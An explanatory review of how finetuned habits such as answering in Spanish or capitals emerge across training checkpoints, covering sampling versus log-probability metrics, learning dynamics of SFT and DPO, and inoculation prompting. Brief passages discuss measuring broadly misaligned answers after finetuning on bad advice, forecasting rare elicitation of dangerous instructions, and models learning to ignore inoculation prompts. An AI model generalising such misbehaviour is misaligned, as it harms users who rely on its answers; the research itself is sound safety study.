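# How quickly finetuned language and style behaviours emerge across training checkpoints

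## Measuring a trait across checkpoints: sampled replies and log-probabilities

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write a reply, it draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, usually billions of numbers, which training adjusts. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token across an enormous collection of documents. *Amuro & Char* (Sun and Dredze, 2024) gives a range of 250 billion to 15 trillion tokens for this stage. Finetuning is further training on far less data, usually to produce a particular behaviour.

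Finetuning often teaches a model more than the task in the examples. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on school arithmetic problems with solutions in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model then answered unrelated questions the same way. A test of the finished model cannot show how quickly such a habit emerged during training or whether anyone could have noticed it early. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for treating models as "snapshots of time-evolving processes", partly because a developer who sees an unwanted bias forming can still rebalance the data during the run.

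### Steps, checkpoints and two kinds of finetuning

At each training step, the program takes a small batch of examples and moves each weight slightly in the direction that should improve the model's performance on that batch. One full pass through the data is an epoch. Sun and Dredze, for instance, finetuned on 6,000 examples in batches of eight for three epochs, or 750 steps per epoch and 2,250 steps in all. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights after a given step. Researchers who keep a series of checkpoints can later test the model as it was at step 100, step 200 and so on.

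In supervised finetuning (SFT), the data are prompts paired with example replies, and each step raises the probability that the model gives to those replies. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model samples its own replies, and each step makes the better-graded ones more likely. The grades come from a human rater, a second model that imitates one, or a program that checks the answer. RL can be slower to teach a behaviour that the model almost never produces, because it can only reward replies that the model samples. A behaviour with a probability of one in ten thousand may go unrewarded for a long time, whereas SFT can teach it from examples that contain it.

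### Counting sampled replies

A trait here is any property a reply can have, such as being in Spanish, being in capitals or flattering the user. The direct way to measure a trait at a checkpoint is to sample replies to a fixed set of prompts and calculate the share that show it, called the trait rate.

Measuring a trait from sampled replies requires a way to decide which replies show it. A simple rule works for capital letters. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, counted a reply as capitalised if at least 80% of its alphabetic tokens were upper-case and it had at least five of them, so that a bare "OK" would not qualify. They asked each model 400 questions and sampled one reply to each. Spanish can be identified with a language detector, a program that guesses which language a text is in. Malice and flattery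 have no such surface features, so a second language model usually judges them. Tan and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge even for Spanish and capitals. It scored each reply from 0 to 100 for each trait, and a reply counted as showing the trait if it scored above 50.

The measured rate of a trait depends on the chosen cut-off. Both groups also measured how often finetuned models give broadly harmful answers, using questions from earlier work by Betley and colleagues. Tan's group counted an answer as misaligned if the judge's alignment score fell below 50, while Kwon's group required a score below 30. They also used different cut-offs for discarding incoherent answers. A rate of 10% in one paper is therefore not equivalent to 10% in the other, but checkpoints within either paper can be compared because its cut-offs stay the same.

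The test prompt can matter even more than the rule. Tan and colleagues tested one of their finetuned models under two system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's message). With "You are a helpful assistant.", 35% of its replies were in capitalised English, and adding "Be concise." raised this to 75%. Kwon and colleagues found a larger gap in models finetuned on bad advice with an inoculation prompt, an instruction in the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait and that researchers remove for testing. These models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time on average with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt put back. Trait rates can therefore be compared across checkpoints only if every checkpoint is tested with the same prompts.

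The measured rate also varies by chance. If the true rate is p and the researcher samples n independent replies, the standard error of the measured rate is √(p(1−p)/n). With a true rate of 50% and 100 replies, the standard error is 5 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 40% to 60%. Neighbouring checkpoints with measured rates of 45% and 55% may therefore have the same true rate.

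Rare traits are worse. Suppose a checkpoint shows a trait with probability 0.0067, about one reply in 150. The chance that 100 samples contain no instance is

$$(1 - 0.0067)^{100} \approx 0.51,$$

so a researcher who draws 100 replies will record a rate of zero slightly more often than not. More generally, suppose that n samples contain no hit. The largest true rate that would still produce such a blank 5% of the time solves (1−p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n. A score of 0 out of 100 is thus compatible with a true rate of 3%. To bring the bound down to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean samples, and takes them again at every checkpoint. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe the same problem at the scale of a product: test sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while a deployed model handles billions a day. When they sampled repeatedly from single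 queries, many turned out to have a small but non-zero probability, often below 0.01, of drawing out the behaviour in question.

### Scoring fixed replies

The other measurement needs no sampling. The researcher writes a reply in advance and computes the probability that each checkpoint gives to it. Since a model produces a reply token by token, the probability of the whole is a product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum:

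$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Here x is the prompt and y is a reply of T tokens. The log-probability is 0 for a reply that is certain and negative otherwise. A value of −0.69 means a probability of 50%, −5 means 0.67%, and −10 means 0.0045%. A reply at −5 will be absent from 100 samples about half the time. Between two checkpoints, a reply might climb from −12 to −7, a 150-fold increase in probability, and most likely still not appear in 100 samples from either. Tan and colleagues therefore switched to log-probabilities, which they call the more sensitive metric, to follow small differences during training.

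Most of the information about a reply's language is at the very start. Suppose the reply to an English question is "El agua hierve a cien grados" (water boils at a hundred degrees). With made-up but plausible numbers, a model that normally answers in English might give "El" a log-probability of −5 and each later token about −0.2, because text that starts in Spanish nearly always continues in Spanish. The total is about −6, of which the first token contributes −5. Strictly, the token that matters is the first one that distinguishes the languages. One solution in Tan's data begins with the name Natalia, which could start a sentence in Spanish, French or German, so the language only becomes clear at the verb that follows.

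Tan and colleagues wrote ten questions with one-word answers, such as the common word for H2O (water, Wasser, agua), and told the model to respond with a single word, so the score for an answer mostly reflects the choice of language. However, one question asks for the opposite of yes, which is "no" in both English and Spanish, so only capitalization can distinguish the two languages on that question.

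The log-probability of a fixed reply does not measure the trait rate, which is the sum of the probabilities of every reply to the prompt that has the trait. There may be an enormous number of such replies, and the probability of any one of them is only a lower bound on the sum. This bound may be close to the trait rate for one-word answers, but it is useless as an estimate for longer ones. A 50-token Spanish reply that averages −0.5 per token has a log-probability of −25, or about one in 70 billion, even if the model always answers in Spanish. The log-probability can also change for reasons unrelated to the trait. If finetuning teaches a model to answer in full sentences, the bare word "Agua" becomes less likely even though the model answers in Spanish just as often.

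One very unlikely reply can also distort the average log-probability. If nine replies have a log-probability of −0.1 (about 90% each) and one has −20, the mean is about −2.1, which corresponds to 12% and isn't close to any of the ten. Tan and colleagues sensibly plotted the individual replies alongside the mean.

Jones and colleagues faced the same trade-off when they estimated how likely a prompt is to draw out dangerous instructions. They used three proxy measures: the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, the probability of a revealing keyword in that sentence given the words before it, and the share of sampled replies that contain the keyword anywhere. The first two take a single pass through the model, but the fixed sentence may not reflect how often the model gives useful instructions in other words. The third is closer to what they wanted to know but takes far more compute. They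 used the single-pass measures for most of their experiments. For finetuned traits, the reasonable practice is to use both log-probabilities and samples, with log-probabilities covering the early part of the run, when samples don't yet show the trait, and samples checking that the fixed replies still represent it.

### Smooth or sudden?

The two measurements can give opposite impressions of the same run. The reason is easier to see if the trait rate p is converted to log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), which are 0 when p is 50% and have no upper or lower limit. Suppose a trait's log-odds are −7 before finetuning and rise by 1 at each checkpoint, reaching +7 at the fourteenth.

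| Checkpoint | Log-odds | Trait rate | Chance that 100 samples show no hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before finetuning) | −7 | 0.09% | 91% |
| 2 | −5 | 0.67% | 51% |
| 4 | −3 | 4.7% | 0.8% |
| 5 | −2 | 12% | practically 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 50% | practically 0 |
| 9 | +2 | 88% | practically 0 |
| 11 | +4 | 98% | practically 0 |
| 14 | +7 | 99.9% | practically 0 |

The rate goes from 12% to 88% in four of the fourteen checkpoints. A chart of trait rates would show a steep rise between two flat stretches, even though nothing special happened at checkpoint 5. For a one-word reply that stands in for the whole trait, the log-probability would show the early climb, because at low rates it nearly equals the log-odds. It also flattens at high rates, moving only from −0.13 to −0.001 as the rate goes from 88% to 99.9%.

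The example also shows why it is harder to tell which trait a model learns first. A second trait that starts at −3 and rises at the same pace reaches 50% at checkpoint 3, four checkpoints before the first trait, only because it started closer to 50%.

A cut-off can similarly make a gradual change look sudden. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, notes that if a model has a continuous score Z and the test reports only the probability that Z exceeds some threshold, a smooth change in Z can appear as a jump. A judge with a cut-off at 50 is one such test. If the typical score drifts from 40 to 60 and scores vary little around it, the trait rate goes from near zero to near 100%.

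Researchers had this argument earlier about model size. Around 2022, several papers reported "emergent abilities", skills that small models seemed to lack and larger ones suddenly had. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that the suddenness came from the scoring. If a model gets each token right with probability q, and the test requires L tokens in a row to be right, the score is roughly q to the power L, treating the tokens as independent. As q rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9, the score on a five-token answer rises from 3% to 59%. In a large collection of benchmark tasks, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. When they rescored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic outputs by counting wrong tokens instead of wrong answers,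 performance improved smoothly with model size. Extra test questions showed that the small models had also been above chance.

Later work has accepted the mechanism but disputed how much it explains. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks that still show a jump under a different metric, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation. It also objects to the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps. For four models of increasing size that score 5, 10, 20 and 90%, the formula gives a value below their threshold, though most people would call the last step a jump.

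Evidence from checkpoints is more relevant to the present question. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measures the probability of the correct option on multiple-choice exams, rather than accuracy, at intermediate pretraining checkpoints and still finds a tipping point. A steady rise in log-odds is unlikely to explain this. A model that guesses among four options starts near 25%, where probability already rises steeply with log-odds, so a steady rise would have been visible from the start.

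Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tracked the probability of a single correct token during the pretraining of small models and found that it stays very low, then jumps between two neighbouring checkpoints. This curve alone is weak evidence of a sudden change, because the table's illusion applies to probabilities that start near zero. Their second experiment provides stronger evidence. They took attention patterns (which earlier tokens the model draws on when it predicts the next) from the checkpoint after the jump and imposed them on the checkpoint before it, which recovered most of the missing performance. This suggests that a specific change occurred inside the model between the two checkpoints.

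Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, avoid the problem of scale by using the loss, which is a negative log-probability. They trained 80 copies of a small model on data that was 10% exam questions. The copies differed only in the random numbers used to reset part of the last layers. Some copies learned the multiple-choice format and others did not, and the two groups remained distinct when scored by loss. They argue that each run either gets the skill or misses it, while the odds of getting it change smoothly with model size or the share of relevant data. A researcher with only one run could therefore mistake a chance result for a general pattern.

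So the choice of metric explains some abrupt changes but not others. However, all of this work concerns abilities, and a model that starts answering in Spanish usually knew Spanish already. Finetuned habits might need fewer new internal parts, which would make real jumps less likely. This is a guess, but it is easy to test by plotting the log-odds and seeing whether the abrupt change is still there.

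Averaging can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making abrupt changes look gradual. Biderman and colleagues cite work by Kangaslahti and others in which a smooth overall loss curve hid abrupt gains in separate skills, which the researchers saw only after splitting the loss by type of example. Similarly, if the replies to a hundred prompts each switch from English to Spanish in a single step, but at different steps, the average changes gradually.

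The spacing of saved checkpoints limits how precisely any metric can date a trait. The models that Baherwani and colleagues studied have checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps until step 143,000. They dated each ability to the midpoint between the first checkpoint that had it and the one before, which later in the run leaves an error of up to 500 steps either way. They found the first checkpoint by binary search, which reduces the number of checkpoints to test but assumes that an ability, once there, stays. They verified this for their tasks, but a style habit that rises and then fades would violate that assumption. If two traits appear between the same two checkpoints, their order can't be determined. This is a problem for finetuning because the runs are short. With one checkpoint per 1,000 steps, the 2,250-step run of Sun and Dredze would have only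 two checkpoints before the end.

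## How one training example changes the probability of other replies

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) derive an approximate formula for how a single training step on one example changes the log-probability of any other reply. They use it to study why training on some prompts changes the replies to others, which a series of checkpoints doesn't explain, although it shows how fast a reply becomes more likely. They then finetune small language models and check whether many kinds of reply become more or less likely as the formula would suggest.

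### One update, three factors

The simplest case is a model that answers with a single word from a vocabulary of V words. For a prompt x, the model computes a score for every word, z(x), and converts the scores into probabilities p(x) with the softmax function, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The training example consists of a prompt x_u and its reply y_u, and x_o is another prompt whose replies the researcher observes.

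The size and direction of the update depend on the model's error on the training example. In SFT the loss is −log p(y_u | x_u), and its gradient with respect to the model's scores (logits) is G = p(x_u) − e, where e is a list with a 1 for the word y_u and a 0 for every other word. If the model gives the correct word a probability of 20%, that word's entry in G is −0.8. This entry moves towards zero as the model learns the example.

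The update moves the weights against this slope, and since both prompts pass through the same weights, the scores for x_o also change. To first order, they change by −ηKG, where η is the learning rate and K is a V-by-V table. The entry in row i and column j is the dot product of the gradient of word i's score at x_o and the gradient of word j's score at x_u, both with respect to the weights. This entry is large and positive if the same changes to the weights would raise both scores. K, called the "empirical neural tangent kernel", therefore measures how similar the two prompts are for this network, which may differ from how similar they look to a person.

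Finally, softmax responds only to differences between scores, so adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing. The matrix A = I − 1pᵀ accounts for this, where I is the identity matrix, 1 a column of ones and p the model's current probabilities at x_o. It subtracts from each word's change the average change, weighted by p. Together:

$$\Delta \log p(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta \, A(x_o) \, K(x_o, x_u) \, G(x_u, y_u)$$

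Suppose the vocabulary is "water", "agua" and "Wasser", the prompt asks for the common name of H2O, and the model gives the three words probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. The training reply is "agua", so G = (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). For simplicity, let K be a number k times the identity matrix, with ηk = 0.5. The scores then change by (−0.35, +0.40, −0.05). Subtracting their probability-weighted average, −0.17, gives log-probability changes of −0.18 for "water", +0.57 for "agua" and +0.12 for "Wasser". "Wasser" becomes more likely, although no example contains it, because "water" loses so much probability. Once "agua" has reached 60%, with "water" at 30% and "Wasser" at 10%, the same calculation gives changes of −0.22 for "water", +0.13 for "agua" and −0.12 for "Wasser", so "Wasser" now becomes less likely.

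For a second question with the same starting probabilities but half the similarity, all the changes are half as large, and with zero similarity the probabilities don't change.

The formula applies at every position of a longer reply, with a sum over the tokens of the training reply, because during training the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens rather than from its own guesses. K then depends on the replies as well as the prompts.

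### What rises, peaks and falls

Ren and Sutherland finetuned Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They used 5,000 examples from each of two public datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback, which give a preferred and a rejected reply to every prompt. SFT used only the preferred reply. Every 25 updates, or 100 examples, they measured the average log-probability of 14 kinds of reply to 500 of the training prompts. They later repeated these measurements during DPO, which also trains on the rejected replies.

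| Reply scored | During SFT | During DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply (the one SFT trains on) | Rises throughout | May rise briefly, then falls |
| Rejected reply to the same prompt | Rises a little, then falls | Falls faster than the preferred reply |
| GPT-4 rephrasings of the preferred reply | Rise a little, then fall | Fall faster than the preferred reply |
| Preferred reply to a different training prompt | Rises, but more slowly | Falls |
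| Preferred reply to a test prompt | Rises a little, then falls | Falls |
| Random English sentence | Same, with an earlier peak | Falls |
| Words in scrambled order | Fall from the start | Fall |

They explain the peaks in the SFT column by two opposing effects. Early in training, the error is large, and each update also raises the probability of replies similar to the trained one. As the model learns the examples, the error shrinks and this effect weakens, while updates continue to shift probability from all other replies to the trained one.

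A control supports the role of similarity. The probability of rephrasings of the preferred reply fell more slowly than that of the answer the model had given before finetuning, while the probability of rephrasings of the rejected reply fell about as fast as that answer's. Training on the rejected replies instead reversed the pattern, which a property of the rephrasings themselves, such as GPT-4's fluency, would not have done.

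The steady fall in the probability of scrambled text is harder to explain with Ren and Sutherland's formula. They expect such text to have almost no similarity to the trained reply, and say that this leaves only the downward pressure. But under their formula, an update with zero similarity would not change the text's probability. The fall implies that the updates do affect scrambled text, perhaps by making ordinary word order more likely in every context.

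### How a style reaches new prompts

A style is something the training replies share while their content varies. Tan and colleagues' experiment used arithmetic problems with Spanish solutions. At an unrelated prompt, the effects of training on these examples partly cancel for content words, because they differ from example to example, but every example makes a Spanish opening more likely. If each update added only 0.05 to the log-odds of a Spanish opening, 100 updates would raise the log-odds from −5 to 0, and the probability from 0.67% to 50%. An inoculation prompt that tells the model to use Spanish should weaken this effect from the start, because it reduces the model's error on a Spanish reply.

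This would also explain why a shared style lasts, whereas the probability of the rephrasings in the experiment peaked and then fell. Every new batch trains the style directly, much as training on other prompts kept raising the probability of the replies to those prompts.

Ren and Sutherland didn't train on languages or capitals, so all of this is extrapolation. Their evidence on style is mixed. Rephrasings that kept the format but changed the meaning usually had higher probabilities than those that kept the meaning but changed the format, which they read as a sign that SFT might favour format over meaning. However, this difference may have existed before finetuning. The gap between training prompts and test prompts was larger for the rephrasings that kept the meaning, which suggests that SFT might favour meaning instead.

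They also propose an explanation for some hallucinations. The table's most surprising row is the preferred reply to a different training prompt, which becomes more likely even as an answer to an unrelated question. A finetuned model might therefore answer question A with facts or phrases it learned for question B. They are right to call this explanation hypothetical, because the curves track the total log-probability of whole replies. That total can also rise when the model learns the dataset's tone and sentence patterns without borrowing any facts. Distinguishing the two would require sampling answers and checking them for facts from the wrong training example.

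### Preference training and the squeezing effect

Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen reference copy of the model. In the decomposition, the main change is to the error term:

$$G_{\text{DPO}} \approx \beta(1-a)(e_- - e_+)$$

Here e₊ and e₋ mark the preferred and rejected replies, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. The number a, which lies between 0 and 1, starts at 0.5 and grows as the model separates the two replies more clearly than the reference does, so pairs the model already separates well have less effect.

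The probability of the preferred reply fell, although one would expect it to rise. The probabilities of the rejected reply and every other reply in the table also fell, while the gap between the preferred and rejected replies widened. Probabilities must sum to one, so some output outside the table must have become more probable.

Ren and Sutherland attribute the loss to training that pushes down an already unlikely reply. Suppose the model gives "water" 80%, "agua" 19% and "Wasser" 1%, and an update pushes down "Wasser" with ηk = 1. Reversing the sign of the SFT update changes the scores by +0.80, +0.19 and −0.99. Each word except the penalised one gets an increase equal to its current probability, so "water" gets by far the largest. After softmax, the probabilities are about 88%, 11% and 0.2%. "Agua" loses almost 8 percentage points even though the update didn't penalise it, while "Wasser"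 could lose at most 1. Pushing down "water" instead would leave 73%, 26% and 1.1%, which is closer to what one would want.

"Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning" describes a "squeezing effect" that occurs when training penalises a word. It proves that, if only the model's last layer learns, the penalised word always becomes less likely and the most likely of the remaining words always becomes more likely. The other words all gain equally if the starting distribution is flat, but all lose probability if one word dominates. In a simulation with 50 words, penalising one with a probability of about 0.00001 raised the probability of the top word and lowered that of all the others, including several that had been fairly likely.

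To find where the lost probability went in the language models, Ren and Sutherland tracked the most likely token at each position, given the preceding words of the preferred reply. The summed log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO. By comparison, SFT had raised that of the trained reply from −130 to −90. The most likely tokens don't necessarily form a coherent answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability may be why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO. Other replies also lost probability faster when DPO followed ten epochs of SFT rather than one, as expected if longer SFT makes the distribution more peaked and the rejected replies less likely.

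The effect should be weaker if the rejected replies come from the model itself, since it rarely samples very unlikely ones. This would partly explain why DPO often works better on the model's own fresh samples (on-policy) than on replies that people or other models wrote in advance (off-policy).

The proof covers only a push down, whereas DPO pairs it with a push up. If the two replies were single words after the same prompt, the terms containing the model's own probabilities would cancel, and in the simplified example the preferred word would always gain. Squeezing under DPO therefore depends on longer replies, where the two texts diverge and the pushes act in different contexts. The rising probabilities of the top tokens are good evidence that something like squeezing happens, but the one-word proof doesn't establish how much of the decline squeezing causes.

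In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one DPO step on a single pair made the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely. Unrelated replies barely changed, but replies with similar meanings also became more likely. The paper suggests that this "semantic spillover" could also contribute to the eventual fall in the probability of preferred replies. Preferred and rejected replies often resemble each other, so updates from different pairs could well counteract each other.

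### Making rejected replies likelier first

Ren and Sutherland tested a counterintuitive remedy. They added the rejected replies to the SFT data so that DPO would no longer push down replies that were already very unlikely. They trained a Qwen1.5-1.8B model for two epochs on this data, followed by ordinary DPO, and compared it with a model that had the usual SFT. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku judged the two models' answers to about 1,000 test questions.

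| Epochs of DPO | Win rate, GPT-3.5 judge | Win rate, Claude judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The altered model was slightly worse before DPO and better after it. The two judges' estimates of the gain differ widely. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so Claude's 51.5% is no evidence of a gain. The log-probabilities support the proposed mechanism more directly, because those of other replies fell more slowly and those of the top tokens rose less.

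Zhou and Frew (2026), in lecture slides also titled *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, object that the remedy trains the model to give bad answers, and that it may still tend to give them after DPO. In these datasets, though, most rejected replies are just the worse of two reasonable ones. I expect the objection to matter far more where the rejected replies are dangerous.

Other remedies do not change the SFT data. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the downward push once a reply's probability falls below a threshold. It also repeats the small softmax simulations and reports that pushing down a very unlikely word produces almost no update. Ren and Sutherland, by contrast, saw a large rise in the top word's probability, so the size of the effect probably depends on the starting distribution. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) extends the decomposition to models that take images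 as well as text. It attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected replies that the model already finds implausible, because DPO's own weighting often does not reduce their push enough. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply, and proposes using an existing training method that favours flatter regions.

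### Large steps and long runs

The formula is a straight-line approximation, and its error grows roughly with the square of the learning rate. In the first "agua" example, it predicts a rise of 0.57 in log-probability, while the exact softmax calculation gives 0.52. With a step ten times as large, it predicts a rise of 5.7, which would take the probability of "agua" from 20% to about 6,000%, but the exact figure is 99%.

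Over a long run, the similarity table K is the weaker point because it depends on the weights and changes as they do. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that treating it as constant may be too strong for language models, and assume only that it changes slowly. If finetuning changes which prompts the network treats alike, similarities measured at the start could wrongly predict where a style will have spread by the end. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas most finetuning uses optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight. The explanation of the curves accounts for which replies become more or less likely, but doesn't predict the step at which a given reply will peak.

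Later work extends the analysis to RL, where a related first-order equation uses the covariance between a trait and the reward. *Gradient Coupling* (2025) applies the softmax argument to agents trained with GRPO, an RL method that scores several sampled replies to the same prompt against one another. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), describes joint work on the same method. Although the model samples its own replies in GRPO, penalising a wrong answer can also lower the probability of the correct steps within it. Ren and his co-authors estimated which tokens in wrong answers were useful and exempted them from the penalty, which improved average scores on mathematics benchmarks for several Qwen2.5 models.

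## Training on Spanish replies in capital letters

Ren and Sutherland's formula suggests that a style shared by every training reply should spread to unrelated prompts, but they did not train on such a style. In October 2025, Tan and colleagues trained on replies that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters, so nothing in the data indicated which of the two styles the developer wanted. They aimed to teach only one of the styles without changing the replies.

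### The data, and what plain finetuning teaches

The prompts are English school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K dataset. GPT-4o translated the worked solutions, but not the questions, into capitalised Spanish. A model judge scored each translation for correctness from 0 to 100, and the researchers discarded those below 90. For example, the solution to a problem about a girl selling clips to her friends begins "NATALIA VENDIÓ" (Natalia sold).

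Tan's group finetuned GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's finetuning service with the recommended settings, typically one to three epochs with batches of 4 to 16 examples. They then tested the model on 100 random prompts from UltraChat, a collection of general conversations, and it answered these in Spanish and in capitals too.

### Asking for the unwanted trait

To stop the model from picking up Spanish, the researchers used an inoculation prompt. They put the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." before every training example and removed it for testing. For capitals, they used "You always capitalize your responses." The results below are for GPT-4.1.

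| Instruction during training | Spanish on UltraChat | Capitals on UltraChat |
|---|---|---|
| None | Learned | Learned |
| "You always speak in Spanish." | Almost never | Often, but less than with no instruction |
| "You always capitalize your responses." | Still learned | Near zero |

Each instruction suppressed the trait it described. The Spanish instruction also weakened the tendency to write in capitals, and Tan and colleagues say the reason is unclear.

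They repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model with public weights. Here they used two system prompts that they had not paired with inoculated examples, and counted the replies that showed exactly one of the two traits.

| Training | English in capitals, "You are a helpful assistant." | Ordinary Spanish, same prompt | English in capitals, with "Be concise." added | Ordinary Spanish, same prompt |
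|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No inoculation | 1% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| Spanish inoculated | 35% | 4% | 75% | 0% |
| Capitals inoculated | 0% | 100% | 0% | 96% |

The model without inoculation scores low because it learned both traits, and a reply in capitalised Spanish counts in neither column. Inoculating against capitals worked almost perfectly. Inoculating against Spanish worked less well, at least under the first prompt, where 61% of replies fall outside both columns. The table doesn't show whether those replies are ordinary English, which would mean the capitals failed to spread to English replies, or capitalised Spanish, which would mean the inoculation failed.

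Tan and colleagues write that the damage to capitals seen in GPT-4.1 does not occur in Qwen. Their chart for this claim uses the system prompt "Be concise.", which favours the claim. The 35% figure under the more common prompt makes the claim much less secure.

### The two traits during training

For the Qwen runs, the researchers trained on 2,000 examples for one epoch at a learning rate of 0.0001. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Only the reply tokens counted towards the loss, so the model did not learn to produce the inoculation prompt.

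At checkpoints during training, the researchers scored two versions of each of the ten one-word answers under the system prompt "Respond with a single word." For the question about H2O, the versions were "WATER", in English capitals, and "Agua", in Spanish with ordinary capitalization. Neither matches the style of the training data, which would be "AGUA".

When the training prompt asked for Spanish, the log-probabilities of the capitalised English answers quickly rose to nearly 0, close to certainty, while those of the ordinary Spanish answers levelled off early. When the training prompt asked for capitals, the pattern reversed.

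Tan and colleagues give a step count only for a companion experiment, which trained on a mixture of German and Spanish replies. In that experiment, the language trained without an inoculation prompt became highly probable in fewer than 50 steps. If the batches held 4 to 16 examples, as in the GPT-4.1 runs, 50 steps would cover 200 to 800 examples. Capitals probably became common about as quickly, since both experiments used the same model, learning rate and source of questions.

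The two curves need to be read together. Suppose that a model answers in Spanish with probability s and in capitals with probability c, independently of each other. "WATER" then has probability (1−s)c and "Agua" has s(1−c). With made-up values for s and c:

| What the model has learned | s | c | Log-probability of "WATER" | Log-probability of "Agua" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1% | 1% | −4.6 | −4.6 |
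| Both | 95% | 95% | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Capitals only | 1% | 95% | −0.06 | −7.6 |
| Spanish only | 95% | 1% | −7.6 | −0.06 |

The high score for "WATER" is the evidence that the model failed to learn Spanish, since it requires the model to have learned capitals and kept to English. The low score for "Agua" does not show this, because a model that learned both traits would answer "AGUA" and also give "Agua" a low score.

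In this simple calculation, "Agua" should become less likely as capitals become more common. Tan and colleagues saw its probability level off instead, which may mean that the model still became slightly more likely to reply in Spanish. The 4% of ordinary Spanish replies from the same kind of model would fit that reading, though language and capitalisation need not be independent in real models.

### Less error to correct

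Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so there is less pressure during training to change the model's general behaviour. In the later ICLR conference version, they changed this wording to "less surprising in-context". They also weakened the title's claim from "can suppress them" to "can reduce trait expression".

Suppose the log-odds of a Spanish opening to an arithmetic question are −5 without the instruction and +3 with it. The probability of Spanish is then 0.67% without the instruction and 95% with it, so the error term in Ren and Sutherland's formula is about 0.99 or 0.05, respectively, on the first training example. The instruction therefore makes the first push towards Spanish about 21 times weaker. It doesn't mention capitals, so it doesn't weaken the push towards them.

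The difference persists over the whole run. If training takes the log-odds of Spanish to +5 in both cases, they rise by 10 without the instruction and by 2 with it. Suppose the full rise carries over to a test prompt where the log-odds also started at −5. They then end at +5 (99% Spanish) after plain finetuning and at −3 (about 5%) after inoculated finetuning.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) derives a similar result for preference training. It defines a score for how much more likely the instruction makes a reply y to a prompt x:

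$$A = \log \frac{p_{\text{with}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{without}}(y \mid x)}$$

The model assigns the two probabilities to the reply before training, one with the instruction and one without. If the training data favour y by a reward r, training with the instruction leaves r − βA to be learned, where β is the same constant as in DPO. If the instruction raises a Spanish reply's log-probability from −5 to −0.05, A is 4.95. If the instruction makes a reply no more likely, A is zero and the model has as much to learn as it would without the instruction.

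This account implies that inoculation depends on the model continuing to follow the instruction. A commenter on the announcement that Tan and colleagues published jointly with Wichers and colleagues pointed out that the model may learn to ignore the instruction if the data also contain many good replies after an instruction to behave badly. The instruction then no longer makes the bad replies likely, so training on them pushes the model towards bad behaviour in general.

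The second group had independently tested the same method on other tasks. They proposed choosing inoculation prompts by how strongly each one draws out the trait before finetuning, which follows from the account. In later experiments, this was a good rule of thumb but didn't explain every result.

### Alice and Bob

If an instruction works because it makes the model expect the trait, any phrase that creates the same expectation should also work, even one that doesn't mention the trait. To test this, Tan and colleagues first created such phrases by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in capitals after "You are Alice." and in Spanish after "You are Bob." A third set of examples paired "You are a helpful assistant." with ordinary English, so that neither habit would become the default.

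In the second stage, they finetuned this model on Spanish replies in capital letters, with either "You are Alice." or "You are Bob." before every example. If the proposed explanation is right, training with the Alice prompt should leave the model replying in ordinary Spanish, because the prompt accounts for the capitals, while training with the Bob prompt should leave it replying in capitalised English.

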